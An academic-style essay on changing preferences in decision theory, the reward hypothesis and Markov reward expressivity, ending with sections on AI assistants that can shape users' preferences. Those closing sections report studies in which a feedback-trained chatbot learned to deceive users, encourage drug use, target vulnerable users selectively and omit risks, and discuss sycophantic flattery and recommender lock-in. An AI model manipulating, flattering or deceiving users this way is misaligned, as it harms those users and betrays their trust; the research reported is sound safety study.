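Moss is right that the parent's figures are less secure than the odds of a coin toss. But if the parent refuses to use them, he still has to decide whether to adopt, and he will be relying on a guess that uses less of the evidence. He could instead check how large an error in the figures would change his decision. Here a small error would be enough. If 25% of people like him valued parenthood at −12 and 65% at 3, adopting would have an expected utility of −0.05, and moving one more percentage point from the first group to the second would make it positive. He has learned that the decision is close, which is useful even if he doesn't know the exact probabilities.

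Once he has estimated the utility of parenthood, he still has to decide how much weight to give it. The parents who report a utility of 10 are judging by values they may have acquired from having children, and he doesn't have those values yet.

### An investor who expects to become more or less cautious

Weighing up different selves also requires a common scale for their utilities, just as the diner needed one for her possible tastes. *Equilibrium investment under dynamic preference uncertainty* (De Gennaro Aquino, Desmettre and colleagues, 2025) uses money as the scale for an investor who knows how cautious she is now but not how cautious she will be when she cashes in her investments. Her caution changes randomly over time, and these changes may be linked to the stock market.

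For each attitude to risk that she might end up with, De Gennaro Aquino and colleagues calculate a certainty equivalent, the sure sum that she would then find exactly as good as her uncertain final wealth. They apply a further function to these sums, which can express how she feels about the uncertainty in her own attitudes, and average the results. The criterion is

J = E[ v( u_γ⁻¹( E[ u_γ(X) | γ ] ) ) ]

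where X is her final wealth, γ is her risk aversion at the end, u_γ is the utility function that goes with it, and v is the further function. The inner expectation gives her expected utility for one final attitude, u_γ⁻¹ converts it into money, and the outer expectation averages over all the attitudes she might have.

De Gennaro Aquino and colleagues point out that this criterion is time-inconsistent. A simpler case than theirs shows why. Suppose an investor's wealth will be either £400 or £25, with equal chance. If it is £400, she can take a further bet with an equal chance of leaving her with £560 or £260. She is equally likely to end up indifferent to risk or with Bernoulli's logarithmic utility, and she won't know which until the end. If v leaves the certainty equivalents unchanged, she simply averages them:

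| | Doesn't bet | Bets if she reaches £400 |
|---|---|---|
| At the start, if indifferent to risk | £212.50 | £217.50 |
| At the start, if logarithmic | £100.00 | £97.67 |
| **Average at the start** | **£156.25** | **£157.59** |
| At £400, if indifferent to risk | £400.00 | £410.00 |
| At £400, if logarithmic | £400.00 | £381.58 |
| **Average at £400** | **£400.00** | **£395.79** |

At the start she plans to take the bet, but when she reaches £400 she declines it, even though she has learned nothing new about her future attitude to risk. She changes her plan because the bet lowers the logarithmic certainty equivalent by £2.33 at the start, when she might still end up with £25, but by £18.42 once she has £400.

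De Gennaro Aquino and colleagues respond to the inconsistency as a sophisticated chooser would. They look for an equilibrium, a strategy that the investor never has reason to abandon, provided she will follow it from then on. They trace this idea to Strotz, who treated a person's successive selves as players in a game. In the example, the investor should recognise from the start that she won't take the bet. In their model, the equilibrium investment in shares is the usual amount for an investor with her present attitude to risk, plus an adjustment for expected changes in that attitude. The adjustment can lead her to hold more shares or fewer, depending on such things as whether she is becoming more or less cautious and how her caution moves with the market.

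The inconsistency comes from the conversion into money, not from the change in tastes alone. De Gennaro Aquino and colleagues note that earlier work avoided it by averaging the utilities directly, without certainty equivalents. An investor who did this would maximise expected utility over outcomes that include her final wealth and her final attitude to risk, so she would have no reason to abandon her plan on reaching £400. But she would first have to decide how a unit of utility for her cautious self compares with a unit for her bold self, and she can't work that out from her choices about money under either attitude.

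## An agent with two aims and one reward function

The addict and the young nobleman had trouble keeping to a plan because their values were going to change. A woman whose values never change can have the same trouble if she has two aims and discounts one faster than the other. The fault could lie in expected utility theory, or in the narrower practice, standard in Markov decision processes, of giving each step a Markov reward, which depends only on the present state and action. A history-dependent reward can also depend on what happened earlier.

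The computer scientist Richard Sutton claimed in 2004 that we can think of "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" as maximising the expected total of a single number, the reward, that an agent receives step by step. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) examine this reward hypothesis in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*.

The hypothesis is easy to satisfy when we want one particular behaviour. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) point out in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* that we can give the agent a reward of 1 whenever it takes the desired action for its present state and −1 whenever it doesn't. The hypothesis becomes harder to satisfy when several behaviours would do equally well.

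### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) imagined a designer, Alice, who can convey a task to a learning agent, Bob, only through rewards. The task may be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of courses of events. They found tasks of each kind that no Markov reward can express.

The following case has the same structure as one of their examples. A man wants fish at lunch and meat at dinner, or the reverse, and doesn't mind which. If the state records only whether it is lunch or dinner, a reward function consists of four numbers, one for each food at each meal. Suppose these are 3 for fish at lunch, 2 for meat at lunch, 1 for fish at dinner and 2 for meat at dinner.

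| | Lunch | Dinner | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish, then meat | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Meat, then fish | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Fish twice | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Meat twice | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The two varied days use each of the four numbers once, and so do the two monotonous days. The combined totals are therefore equal whatever numbers we choose (here both are 8), so the varied days can't both beat the monotonous ones. Discounting dinner doesn't help, because it multiplies both dinner rewards by the same factor. But if the state also records what he had for lunch, we can solve the problem by giving him 1 for a dinner that differs from his lunch and 0 for everything else.

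Another of their examples is the task of always moving in the same direction across a grid, where the state is the agent's present square. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) explains why no Markov reward can express this task. If going north and going east are both best from every square, zigzagging between them is just as good. For a similar reason, no Markov reward can make "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" the only best policy, because if the mixture is best, playing rock every time is too.

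Abel and colleagues found these tasks in nearly every variation of their experiment. They drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, usually with four states and three actions, and tested 200 sets for each variation. The proportion of sets with no suitable reward grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also found an efficient method that either constructs a suitable reward or establishes that there isn't one, but Alice has to know the environment to use it. A task may have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both.

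Another example from the same paper is less troubling. In it, two policies differ only in what the agent would do in a state it never reaches, and Alice accepts one but not the other. No reward function or utility function over what actually happens can separate them. Bowling and colleagues rule out such tasks by assuming that policies with the same outcomes are equally good, which seems fair.

### A fifth condition

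Bowling and colleagues start with preferences over histories and ask when a reward can represent them. If the preferences obey the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, there is a utility function u over histories, and we can define the reward for a step t, taken after a history h, as the change in utility it brings:

r(t; h) = u(h followed by t) − u(h)

These changes add up to the utility of the whole history, so an agent that maximises its expected total reward also maximises expected utility. In this loose sense, the reward hypothesis is true of anyone who obeys the four axioms. But the reward for a step may depend on everything that came before it, as the man's reward for a meat dinner depends on his lunch.

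To get a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth condition, Temporal γ-Indifference. It requires that putting the same step in front of any two futures multiply the difference in value between them by a factor from 0 to 1, so the step can shrink a preference but never reverse it. The factor may depend on the step but not on the futures.

They state the condition in terms of lotteries, so that it doesn't presuppose utilities. When the factor is 1, for example, a traveller with an even chance of a week in Rome or a week in hospital must not care whether a night in an airport hotel would come before Rome or before the hospital. She has the same chance of the hotel either way, and delaying Rome must be no worse for her than delaying the hospital.

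Bowling and colleagues proved that preferences satisfy the four axioms and the fifth condition if and only if there are a reward r and a discount γ, both depending only on the latest step, such that

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h)

The discount can therefore vary from step to step, which the usual decision process doesn't allow.

The man who wants varied meals breaks the fifth condition, because multiplying by a factor from 0 to 1 cannot reverse a preference or create one. After a fish lunch he prefers meat for dinner, and after a meat lunch he prefers fish. If he prefers one of these dinners when we ask about dinner alone, one of the lunches reverses his preference. If he is indifferent about dinner alone, both lunches create a preference.

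Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh had already obtained a similar result from a condition they call memorylessness, which requires that an agent's ranking of possible futures not depend on how she reached her present state. Each step then has a reward and a positive multiplier on the value of everything that follows. Bowling and colleagues showed that memorylessness amounts to their own condition without the upper limit of 1 on the multiplier.

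Suppose a concert-goer damages her hearing, which subtracts 5 units at once and multiplies the value of every later concert by one half. She still ranks the concerts in the same order, so her preferences can be memoryless. But a plain sum of rewards can't represent those preferences unless the state records the injury, because otherwise the same concert would add the same amount before and after the injury. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh found that a plain sum requires a stronger condition, additivity. Additivity implies, among other things, that an agent can choose the best version of one part of a history without considering the other parts.

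They also consider agents for whom only the start and finish matter, as in chess but not in figure skating. The total reward is then the number assigned to the final state minus the number assigned to the initial one. Keramati and Gutkin's rewards for reducing a bodily need work this way when the animal doesn't discount future rewards.

### Work today or work tomorrow

The man's desire for variety is a single aim that concerns both meals. The fifth condition can also fail when an agent combines two aims that each satisfy it, as Pitis (2023) showed in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*.

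Suppose a woman can either work or play each day. A day's work is worth 1 to her and a day's play is worth 1.5. She discounts future work by a factor of 0.9 per day, since its benefits come later anyway, and future play by a factor of 0.5 per day, because she cares mainly about enjoying herself now. She compares plans by adding up the discounted values of the work and play in each.

| | Work | Play | Better option |
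|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 1 | 1.5 | Play |
| Tomorrow, as she sees it today | 0.9 | 0.75 | Work |
| Tomorrow, when it arrives | 1 | 1.5 | Play |

She decides to play today and work tomorrow, but when tomorrow comes she plays again. She discounts each aim at a constant rate, as Strotz recommended, and the reversal appears only when she adds the two together.

If she faces the same choice every day, she does badly by her own standards. These are the values of four plans, as she sees them on the first day:

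| Plan | Work | Play | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work every day | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Play today, then always work | 9 | 1.5 | 10.5 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 8.1 | 2.25 | 10.35 |
| Play every day | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Every morning she adopts the second plan, so she ends up following the fourth. Pitis calls a case like this the Procrastinator's Peril. Foresight alone doesn't prevent it. If her choice today doesn't affect her later choices, playing today adds 1.5 to her total and working adds 1, so a sophisticated chooser would also play every day.

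Her preferences on the first day break the fifth condition. She prefers play to work by 0.5 when both would start immediately, but prefers work to play by 0.15 when an empty day comes before each.

Pitis proved that no choice of weights for the two aims avoids the problem. Suppose her overall preferences obey the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and she is indifferent between two prospects whenever they are equally good for each aim. By a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, her overall value must then be a weighted sum of the values of work and play, with the same weights in every situation. If she is also dynamically consistent, her overall preferences must have a single discount for each step. When two futures are equally good for play but not for work, a day's delay multiplies the difference in their overall value by 0.9, so her overall discount must be 0.9. When two futures differ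 only in how good they are for play, the same reasoning gives an overall discount of 0.5. It can't be both, so the aims can share a Markov reward over the original states only if they have the same discount.

The same problem arises when the aims belong to different people. Pitis describes a household robot that serves a couple, Alice and Bob, who may not be equally patient. The impossibility would disappear if there were a correct rate at which everyone should discount the future, because the robot could use that rate for both of them. Anyone who claims there is such a rate would have to show that the less patient partner is making a mistake.

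### Keeping the plan and what it costs

Pitis solves this by letting the weights depend on history. After each step, the agent multiplies each aim's weight by that aim's discount. The woman starts with a weight of 1 for work and 1 for play, and on the second day the weights are 0.9 and 0.5. Work is then worth 0.9 to her and play 0.75, as she had expected, so she works.

Only the ratio of the weights affects her choice, so we can rescale them to keep the weight of work at 1. The reward for a day's work then stays at 1, while the reward for a day's play falls from 1.5 to 0.83 on the second day and 0.46 on the third. If she discounts these rewards by 0.9 a day, she gets the totals in the table of plans, and the best plan is still the best when she reconsiders it later.

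In general, the agent has to remember one number for each aim. This woman only has to remember how many days have passed since she made the plan, because both of her discounts are constant and she can work out the weights from that count. If an illness could change how quickly she discounted play, she would have to remember the numbers instead. Once her state includes them, her reward is Markov again.

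To stay consistent, she has to give play only 0.0028 times the weight of work by the eleventh day, so she would turn down 350 units of play for one unit of work. She would do so because she is still following her ranking from the first day, when she cared little about play ten days ahead, not because she thinks play has become less enjoyable. Pitis accepts that dynamic consistency gives the first day's preferences authority over all later ones, and doesn't think one generation should have to follow its ancestors' preferences. Pettigrew had a similar reason for refusing to require fixed weights for a person's past and future selves.

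Pitis therefore proposes a compromise called historical discounting. The agent sets an aim's weight each day by blending the weight inherited from the day before, after its usual discount, with the weight she would give the aim if she were starting afresh. If the inherited weight makes up 90% of the blend and we keep the weight of work at 1, the weight of play drops to 0.6 on the second day and gradually approaches 0.2. The woman still plays on the first day and works afterwards, but she will always accept a day's play worth more than 5 units.

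In a version with slightly different numbers, Pitis also lets the agent's values change over the first ten days, until she wants to play one day in ten. If she starts afresh every day, she plays for five days before settling into this pattern, and gets 82% of the best possible total, judged by her first-day values. With 90% inherited weight, she plays once, works for 14 days and then settles into the same pattern, and gets 97%. She is no longer strictly consistent, but she loses little by her first-day values, and her later values still have some influence on what she does.

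### Aims that break the axioms themselves

The man with his two meals, the walker who keeps to one direction and the woman who keeps to her plan can all maximise a fixed utility function over histories. These cases are evidence against assigning rewards to states that record too little, but not against maximising expected utility. Bowling and colleagues also discuss aims that conflict with the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and recording more in the state isn't enough to accommodate those.

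Some aims set a limit on an average. For example, a courier might want to earn as much as she can while keeping her expected lateness to at most ten minutes.

| | Expected earnings | Expected lateness |
|---|---|---|
| Normal round | £20 | 10 minutes |
| Overbooked round | £50 | 16 minutes |
| Even chance of a normal round or a day off | £10 | 5 minutes |
| Even chance of an overbooked round or a day off | £25 | 8 minutes |

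She prefers the normal round to the overbooked one, which exceeds the limit. But she prefers an even chance of the overbooked round to an even chance of the normal one, because both gambles are within the limit and the overbooked round pays better. Her preferences violate independence in the same way as those of the man with the $3 million gamble, and Gustafsson's money pump works against her too.

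If the courier's contract fined her for being late too often in a month, she could include the fine in the utility of the month's history, and there would be no conflict with expected utility theory. A limit on expected lateness is different, because a single history doesn't show whether she respected it. An overbooked round can be acceptable because she might have had the day off, even though she didn't, and it is hard to see why that possibility should matter to her customers.

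Some forms of risk aversion cause a similar problem. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, a game first pays a player 0 or 1 at random and then lets her choose whether to add 0 or 1. If she dislikes variance enough, she should add 1 after receiving 0 and add 0 after receiving 1, so that her total is always 1. They attribute the problem to a failure of the fifth condition and suggest recording the first payment in the state.

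Recording the payment makes her choices in this game possible, but her preferences also break independence. Suppose she scores every prospect by its expected total minus three times its variance. Always adding 1 gives her a total of 1 or 2, which scores 1.5 − 3 × 0.25 = 0.75, while choosing the opposite gives her a certain total of 1, which scores 1. She therefore plans to add nothing if she receives 1 first. Yet she prefers a certain total of 2 to a certain total of 1, so if she receives 1 and scores her options again, she will abandon the plan. Bernoulli's logarithmic utility function makes an agent cautious without causing this problem.

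Other agents give one aim absolute priority over another, which conflicts with continuity. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) drops continuity but keeps memorylessness and the other axioms. The reward then becomes a list of numbers in order of importance, and a later number matters only when the earlier ones are tied. An autonomous taxi with such a reward could put safety before speed, but it would never drive if every journey carried some risk.

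Miura (2023) showed in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* that a reward with several numbers per step can pick out any set of deterministic policies, apart from degenerate cases. Several numbers can therefore express tasks that one number can't, such as the varied meals. Bowling and colleagues reply that every task that needs several numbers breaks at least one of their five conditions. The varied meals break only the fifth, so the man's preferences remain compatible with expected utility.

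### Whether states come before goals

In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) compare rewards to the words of a language. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, just as the zero point and unit of utility are arbitrary. A reward function gets its meaning from how it ranks policies, so two functions that rank them the same way express the same goal. They also compare eleven ways of expressing goals, including limits, priorities and sensitivity to risk, and classify eight as more expressive than Markov reward. They leave open which axioms a goal should satisfy.

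They also show why we can't combine two aims by combining the behaviour that suits each. Suppose a rat is heading for a large cheese, with a small blue cheese on one side of the direct path and a small pink cheese on the other. Its best route passes the blue cheese when it wants the blue one, and the pink cheese when it wants the pink one. A rat that wants both and averages the two routes walks straight to the large cheese and misses the small ones. It has to combine the aims first and then look for a route.

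In *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) question the assumption that an agent has a description of the world before it has a goal. Someone who only wants to reach the park can treat all the routes there as equivalent. If she also wants a coffee on the way, she has to distinguish the routes that pass her café from those that don't. In their account, the goal determines which experiences belong to the same state.

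This helps explain why people disagree about the reward hypothesis. If we can choose the states to suit the goal, rewards over states are enough for anyone who obeys the four axioms, because the state can include the whole history if necessary. Such rewards often aren't enough when the states are already fixed. Amir and colleagues describe a rat's goal as changing when the rat goes from hungry to thirsty, but a single reward function like Keramati and Gutkin's could produce the same behaviour.

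Including the whole history is rarely practical. With four states and three actions, there can be nearly four billion trillion different histories of 20 steps, and an agent would hardly ever meet the same one twice. Researchers have therefore looked for richer but still manageable ways of specifying goals. One of these, the reward machine, tracks which stage of a task the agent has reached and changes the reward function accordingly. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compared 17 such methods in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* and concluded that none could express nearly everything and was also easy to optimise with current techniques.

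Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, asks how little an agent can remember and still evaluate plans one step at a time. An agent can treat two histories as the same if they end in the same physical state, if it values each later plan the same after either, and if they remain equivalent after any further step. The agent may then need to remember much less than the full history, and under further conditions what it remembers splits into one part for beliefs and another for tastes. But Haskell assumes dynamic consistency, so the result shows what the woman needs to remember to keep to her first plan, not whether she should keep to it on the eleventh day.

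## An AI assistant whose user's preferences change

The procrastinating woman and the young nobleman had to choose between their own earlier and later values. The designer of an AI assistant has to make that choice for its users, and the assistant may itself change what they value. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she asks it to ignore that instruction and help her order fast food.

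The assistant could reasonably obey either instruction. But if its designers trained it to maximise Alice's future satisfaction, it may have learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than urging her to eat well. She would then eat badly and feel truly satisfied, which might have horrified her when she gave the first instruction.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

A standard Markov decision process has one reward function. Carroll and colleagues define a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, which has a reward function R_θ for each cognitive state θ the user might be in. A cognitive state includes anything that affects how the user evaluates the assistant's actions, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. The assistant's actions affect both the next state of the world and the user's next cognitive state, so the assistant can change the reward function by which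 the user judges its actions.

In their main example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. If it shows them, he is a conspiracy theorist at the next step. If it leaves him alone, he has his original outlook at the next step. He scores the system's actions as follows:

| | By his original view | By his altered view |
|---|---|---|
| Shows him conspiracy theories | −100 | 100 |
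| Leaves him alone | 10 | −100 |

Before his preferences change, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist. Afterwards, he wants to see them even if he stops being one. The best policy by his original preferences is therefore never to show them, and the best by his altered preferences is always to show them. Carroll and colleagues call a process normatively ambiguous if no policy is best by every reward function that the user could come to have.

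Suppose the system maximises the sum of Bob's rewards as he feels them at each step. He values the first exposure at −100 under his original view and each later one at 100 under his altered view. Over H steps, always showing him conspiracy theories is worth −100 + 100(H − 1) = 100H − 200, and leaving him alone is worth 10H.

| Steps | Always leaves him alone | Always shows him conspiracy theories |
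|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

From three steps onwards, the system does better by converting him. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two reward functions and an irreversible change between them. Influencing the user is optimal over a long enough period if the user's average reward after the change can be higher than the best average without it. They argue that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time have roughly this objective, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

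The system could instead score every step by Bob's initial preferences. It would then leave him alone unless he was already a conspiracy theorist when the designers learned his preferences. In that case, it would keep showing him conspiracy theories, and would convert him again if he recovered by chance. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking Bob again later might not help, because he would report the preference that the system had kept in place.

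An assistant that acts on the user's initial view also doesn't always preserve that view. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he wouldn't enjoy it. An assistant that acted on this ambition would push him into poetry and keep encouraging him, even though he would then hate being a poet and score his life at −10 at every step.

### Eight objectives and how they fail

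Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might give an assistant. The third column shows what an assistant with each objective would do to Bob if he started with his original view and the process lasted at least three steps.

| Objective | How it scores or selects policies | Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each step by the user's view at the time | Converts him | Rewards making users easier to please |
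| Final reward | Every step by the user's last view | Converts him | Ignores all earlier views |
| Initial reward | Every step by the user's first view | Leaves him alone | Locks in the first view, or sacrifices later happiness to it |
| Natural shifts | Each step by the view the user would have had without the system | Leaves him alone | Can still push Derek into poetry |
| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, but the user's views must develop as they would have without the system | Leaves him alone | Rules out helpful influence and often allows only inaction |
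| Myopic reward | The next step only, by the user's present view | Leaves him alone | Still allows influence that pays off at once |
| Privileged reward | Every step by one view that the designer considers correct | Depends on the view | Someone has to choose the view |
| ParetoUD | Acts only if no view that the user could reach rates the policy below inaction | Leaves him alone | Often allows only inaction |

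Final reward gives the system the most incentive to influence the user. To maximise it, the system should convert Bob even if the process lasts only one step, because he will then look back on the exposure and score it at 100 instead of 10. Carroll and colleagues compare this to training language models on people's ratings of finished answers. A model can earn a high rating by giving a good answer, but also by flattering the reader or hiding information.

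The natural-shifts objective lets a user's views develop only as they would have anyway. Left alone, Derek would have kept his ambition, so the assistant still serves it even though this leaves him worse off. Real-time reward with the added constraint avoids this, but an assistant under that constraint couldn't help anyone change for the better, as tutors and therapists do. Both objectives also require us to say what would have happened without the system. For a news feed that has to show something, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as inaction, and admit that this is somewhat arbitrary.

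A myopic system can't plan to convert Bob for the sake of later rewards, but it will show him clickbait he enjoys now, even if the clickbait erodes his trust. A system with a longer planning horizon can take that loss of trust into account, and YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. But a longer horizon may also make it worthwhile to get users addicted.

Some systems only seem myopic. Suppose a recommender always picks the video that it predicts will lead to the longest viewing session, and its designers repeatedly retrain it on the results. Its predictions come to include the effects of its own later recommendations. Carroll and colleagues show that if these predictions are accurate enough, the recommender ends up with the same policy as a system that plans the whole session.

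Carroll and colleagues propose their own standard, ParetoUD, which sets two conditions on an assistant's policy. First, the policy's expected total reward must be at least as high as that of inaction, judged by every set of preferences the user could come to have. Second, no other policy that meets the first condition may be at least as good by every set of preferences and better by at least one. For instance, suppose Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor would be glad to have chosen either career after entering it, and staying undecided is the worst outcome by every set of preferences Taylor could have. The assistant may therefore encourage either career.

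Kanwal and Tran (2026) object in *Constructive Alignment* that inaction always satisfies this criterion. Inaction always satisfies the first condition, but in Taylor's case it fails the second. They are right that the criterion is very conservative, as Carroll and colleagues acknowledge. A single view the user could reach, however unlikely or unpleasant, is enough to rule out an action.

### Adding Bob's cognitive state to the outcome

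We could try redescribing the outcomes to include Bob's cognitive state. They would then be "Bob sees a conspiracy theory while he is a conspiracy theorist", "Bob sees one while he has his original outlook", and so on.

But Bob still scores the first of these at −100 by his original view and 100 by his altered one. The woman choosing between stew and a nap had the same utilities whether she was hungry or full. Bob, however, ranks the same fully described outcomes differently before and after the change, and a more detailed description can't remove that disagreement.

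Carroll and colleagues consider a single reward function that takes Bob's cognitive state as an input. If the function scores each step by Bob's view at that step, it is the same as real-time reward, and the designer has already chosen to favour Bob's current view over his earlier and later ones. If the function doesn't specify which view to use, the designer still has to choose one.

Perhaps Bob has changed his beliefs rather than his preferences. Carroll and colleagues agree that a change in beliefs about the world generally shouldn't count as a change in the reward function, and they have doubts about counting satiety. They still include such things in the cognitive state because current methods of learning rewards from people's behaviour can't reliably separate them from preferences. If Bob's new view rests on falsehoods, a designer could score the system's actions as Bob would if his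 beliefs were correct. That might resolve Bob's case, but it wouldn't help with Derek, who knew from the start that poetry wouldn't make him happy.

Defenders of real-time reward could instead insist that, if the numbers are right, the system ought to convert Bob. This assumes that we can add up rewards over time and compare them between his two views. Carroll and colleagues give an example that makes the second assumption look doubtful:

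| | By her original view | By her altered view |
|---|---|---|
| Influences her | 0 | 20 |
| Leaves her alone | 5 | 25 |

This user prefers to be left alone both before and after her preferences change. Yet over ten steps, leaving her alone throughout scores 50, while influencing her nine times and then leaving her alone scores 0 + 8 × 20 + 25 = 185. The altered scores are the original ones plus 20, which makes no difference to her preferences, so the case for influencing her depends entirely on whether the extra 20 means anything.

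Someone who thinks the numbers measure happiness can argue that the system should influence the user because she would be happier. Carroll and colleagues would respect her wishes, since she never wants to be influenced. Their answer is more convincing for assistants that learn rewards from clicks and ratings, which show what a user prefers at the time but don't provide a common zero for her different views.

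A defender might also say that if Bob really minded becoming a conspiracy theorist, he would have scored the first exposure much lower. In a ten-step process, a score below −800 would stop the system. But if the original Bob may adjust his score to get the outcome he wants, the altered Bob may raise his own scores in reply. Carroll and colleagues point out that this back-and-forth would never end.

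### What the utility function leaves to be settled

An assistant can still maximise expected utility, as Carroll and colleagues themselves prove. Let ξ be a trajectory, the full record of the world's states, the user's cognitive states and the assistant's actions, and let U(ξ) be any utility function over trajectories. As with history-dependent rewards, we can put the whole history in the state of an ordinary decision process. If the reward is U(ξ) at the last step and 0 before it, a policy is optimal in this process if and only if it maximises the expected value of U.

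Most of the eight objectives are utility functions of this kind. The exceptions are ParetoUD and the constrained version of real-time reward, which compare whole policies with inaction. Like the courier's limit on her expected lateness, these two objectives can't be checked by looking at a single history.

Defenders of expected utility theory are therefore right that changing preferences do not refute it. However, the proof applies equally to a utility function that favours converting Bob and one that favours leaving him alone, so which function to choose remains in dispute. One candidate is Pettigrew's weighted average of the utilities of a person's selves, but an assistant that used it might influence which selves there are to average.

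Carroll and colleagues doubt that any general formula will work. They give the example of Diana, who is tired and whose AI personal trainer can either leave her alone or nudge her to exercise. While she is tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once she has exercised and has more energy, she scores a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100, even for times when she is tired.

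These numbers are the same as Bob's. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana but the other system to leave Bob alone, though some would find the nudging paternalistic. A rule that depends only on the rewards and how they change has to treat the two cases alike, so it will get at least one of them wrong.

A defender can answer that a utility function over fully described histories can treat the two cases differently, because exercising and reading conspiracy theories are different outcomes. Carroll and colleagues accept that their description leaves out what distinguishes the cases. They reply that a designer can easily choose a function for Bob alone or for Diana alone, but a general assistant affects people's hobbies, travel plans and politics, and in practice nobody can list in advance everything that makes each kind of influence acceptable.

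A user's changing preferences are a serious difficulty for designers of AI assistants, but they do not make expected utility theory contradictory, because the theory does not specify what anyone should value. Carroll and colleagues are also cautiously optimistic, since people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of how to treat people whose preferences change.

### Evidence from simulated and real users

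*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a chatbot rewarded for its users' approval would learn to exploit them. The researchers repeatedly trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The model learned to encourage users who wanted to abuse drugs or steal, and to claim that a failed booking had gone through. When only 2% of users in therapy conversations rewarded such encouragement, the model learned to recognise those users and behaved normally with everyone else. Adding safety training did little to reduce the harm. Using another model to filter out problematic conversations worked somewhat better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

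Most of this manipulated users' ratings, not their preferences, since the drug users already wanted drugs. But some of the simulated users were undecided about whether to do something harmful, such as try smoking, and gave better ratings if they went ahead. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks when it advised them. The users were language models, so the experiment shows what this kind of training rewards, not how easily real people would give in.

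Real people seem to reward flattery. A *sycophantic* AI system tends to affirm whatever its user thinks. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who had used a sycophantic model rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 participants in total. By the end of one study, which lasted three weeks, users were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from a sycophantic AI as from close friends and family, and they were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions. When offered a choice of response styles, most people preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel most understood, rather than because it gave better advice. Training an assistant to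 maximise how good users feel at each moment would therefore reward it for continuing to flatter them.

Another experiment, reported in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), measured a preference directly. It assigned people to a month of daily conversations with an AI on different kinds of topic. Among those who discussed personal matters, the proportion who preferred to share such matters with a human fell from 82.6% to 72.3%. After adjusting for initial preferences, their odds of preferring an AI at the end were about three times those of people who discussed other things.

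But the participants' tastes may not have changed. Someone confiding in an AI for the first time may simply learn what it is like, as the diner learned about the curry. In that case, a designer who wanted to serve the user's original preferences could welcome the shift, because the user would know better how to satisfy them. If the conversations instead made the user value human company less, the designer would have to choose between the user's earlier and later values. The fall in participants' preference for humans is consistent with either explanation.

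Changes in behaviour on a platform are even harder to interpret. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a large field experiment in which a temporary campaign to promote social good made a platform more engaging long after the campaign ended. The evidence suggests that the recommender learned from what people did during the campaign and changed what it showed them. An observer who saw only the clicks might have concluded that the campaign had changed what people wanted.

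Lock-in may also affect whole populations. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) presents a model in which people and language models learn from each other until confident false beliefs become entrenched. In real chat logs, the range of concepts narrowed around the release of new model versions, which the paper counts as partial support. This evidence concerns beliefs and ideas more than preferences, but an assistant that learns its goals from such users would face Bob's problem on a larger scale.

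### Limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran think that AI systems can't avoid influencing preferences, so designers should limit how they do it. In their proposal, an assistant maximises its estimate of the user's well-being over a whole trajectory, subject to constraints they call meta-preferences. One constraint limits conflict between the user's immediate wants, practical goals, identity and deeper values. Another limits how much she would regret what happened, judged by the preferences she ends up with.

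Like final reward, the constraint on regret wouldn't protect Bob, because he regrets nothing once he is converted. Kanwal and Tran therefore also want to guard against manipulation and distorted beliefs. Each constraint needs a tolerance level, and setting it means deciding, for example, how much inner conflict is acceptable for the sake of greater well-being. Their proposal divides the choice of a utility function into smaller choices that designers can debate one at a time, but someone still has to make them.

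Another approach is to judge influence by how it comes about. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective that is hidden from the user. By this definition, a feed that quietly turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist to get more clicks is manipulative, but a trainer who openly nudges Diana to exercise is not. A utility function over trajectories can reflect this difference if the trajectory records what the user knew. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines real conversations, uses stricter review criteria. They flag an AI for telling users what they should value, so they would flag the trainer if it told Diana that she ought to care more about exercise.

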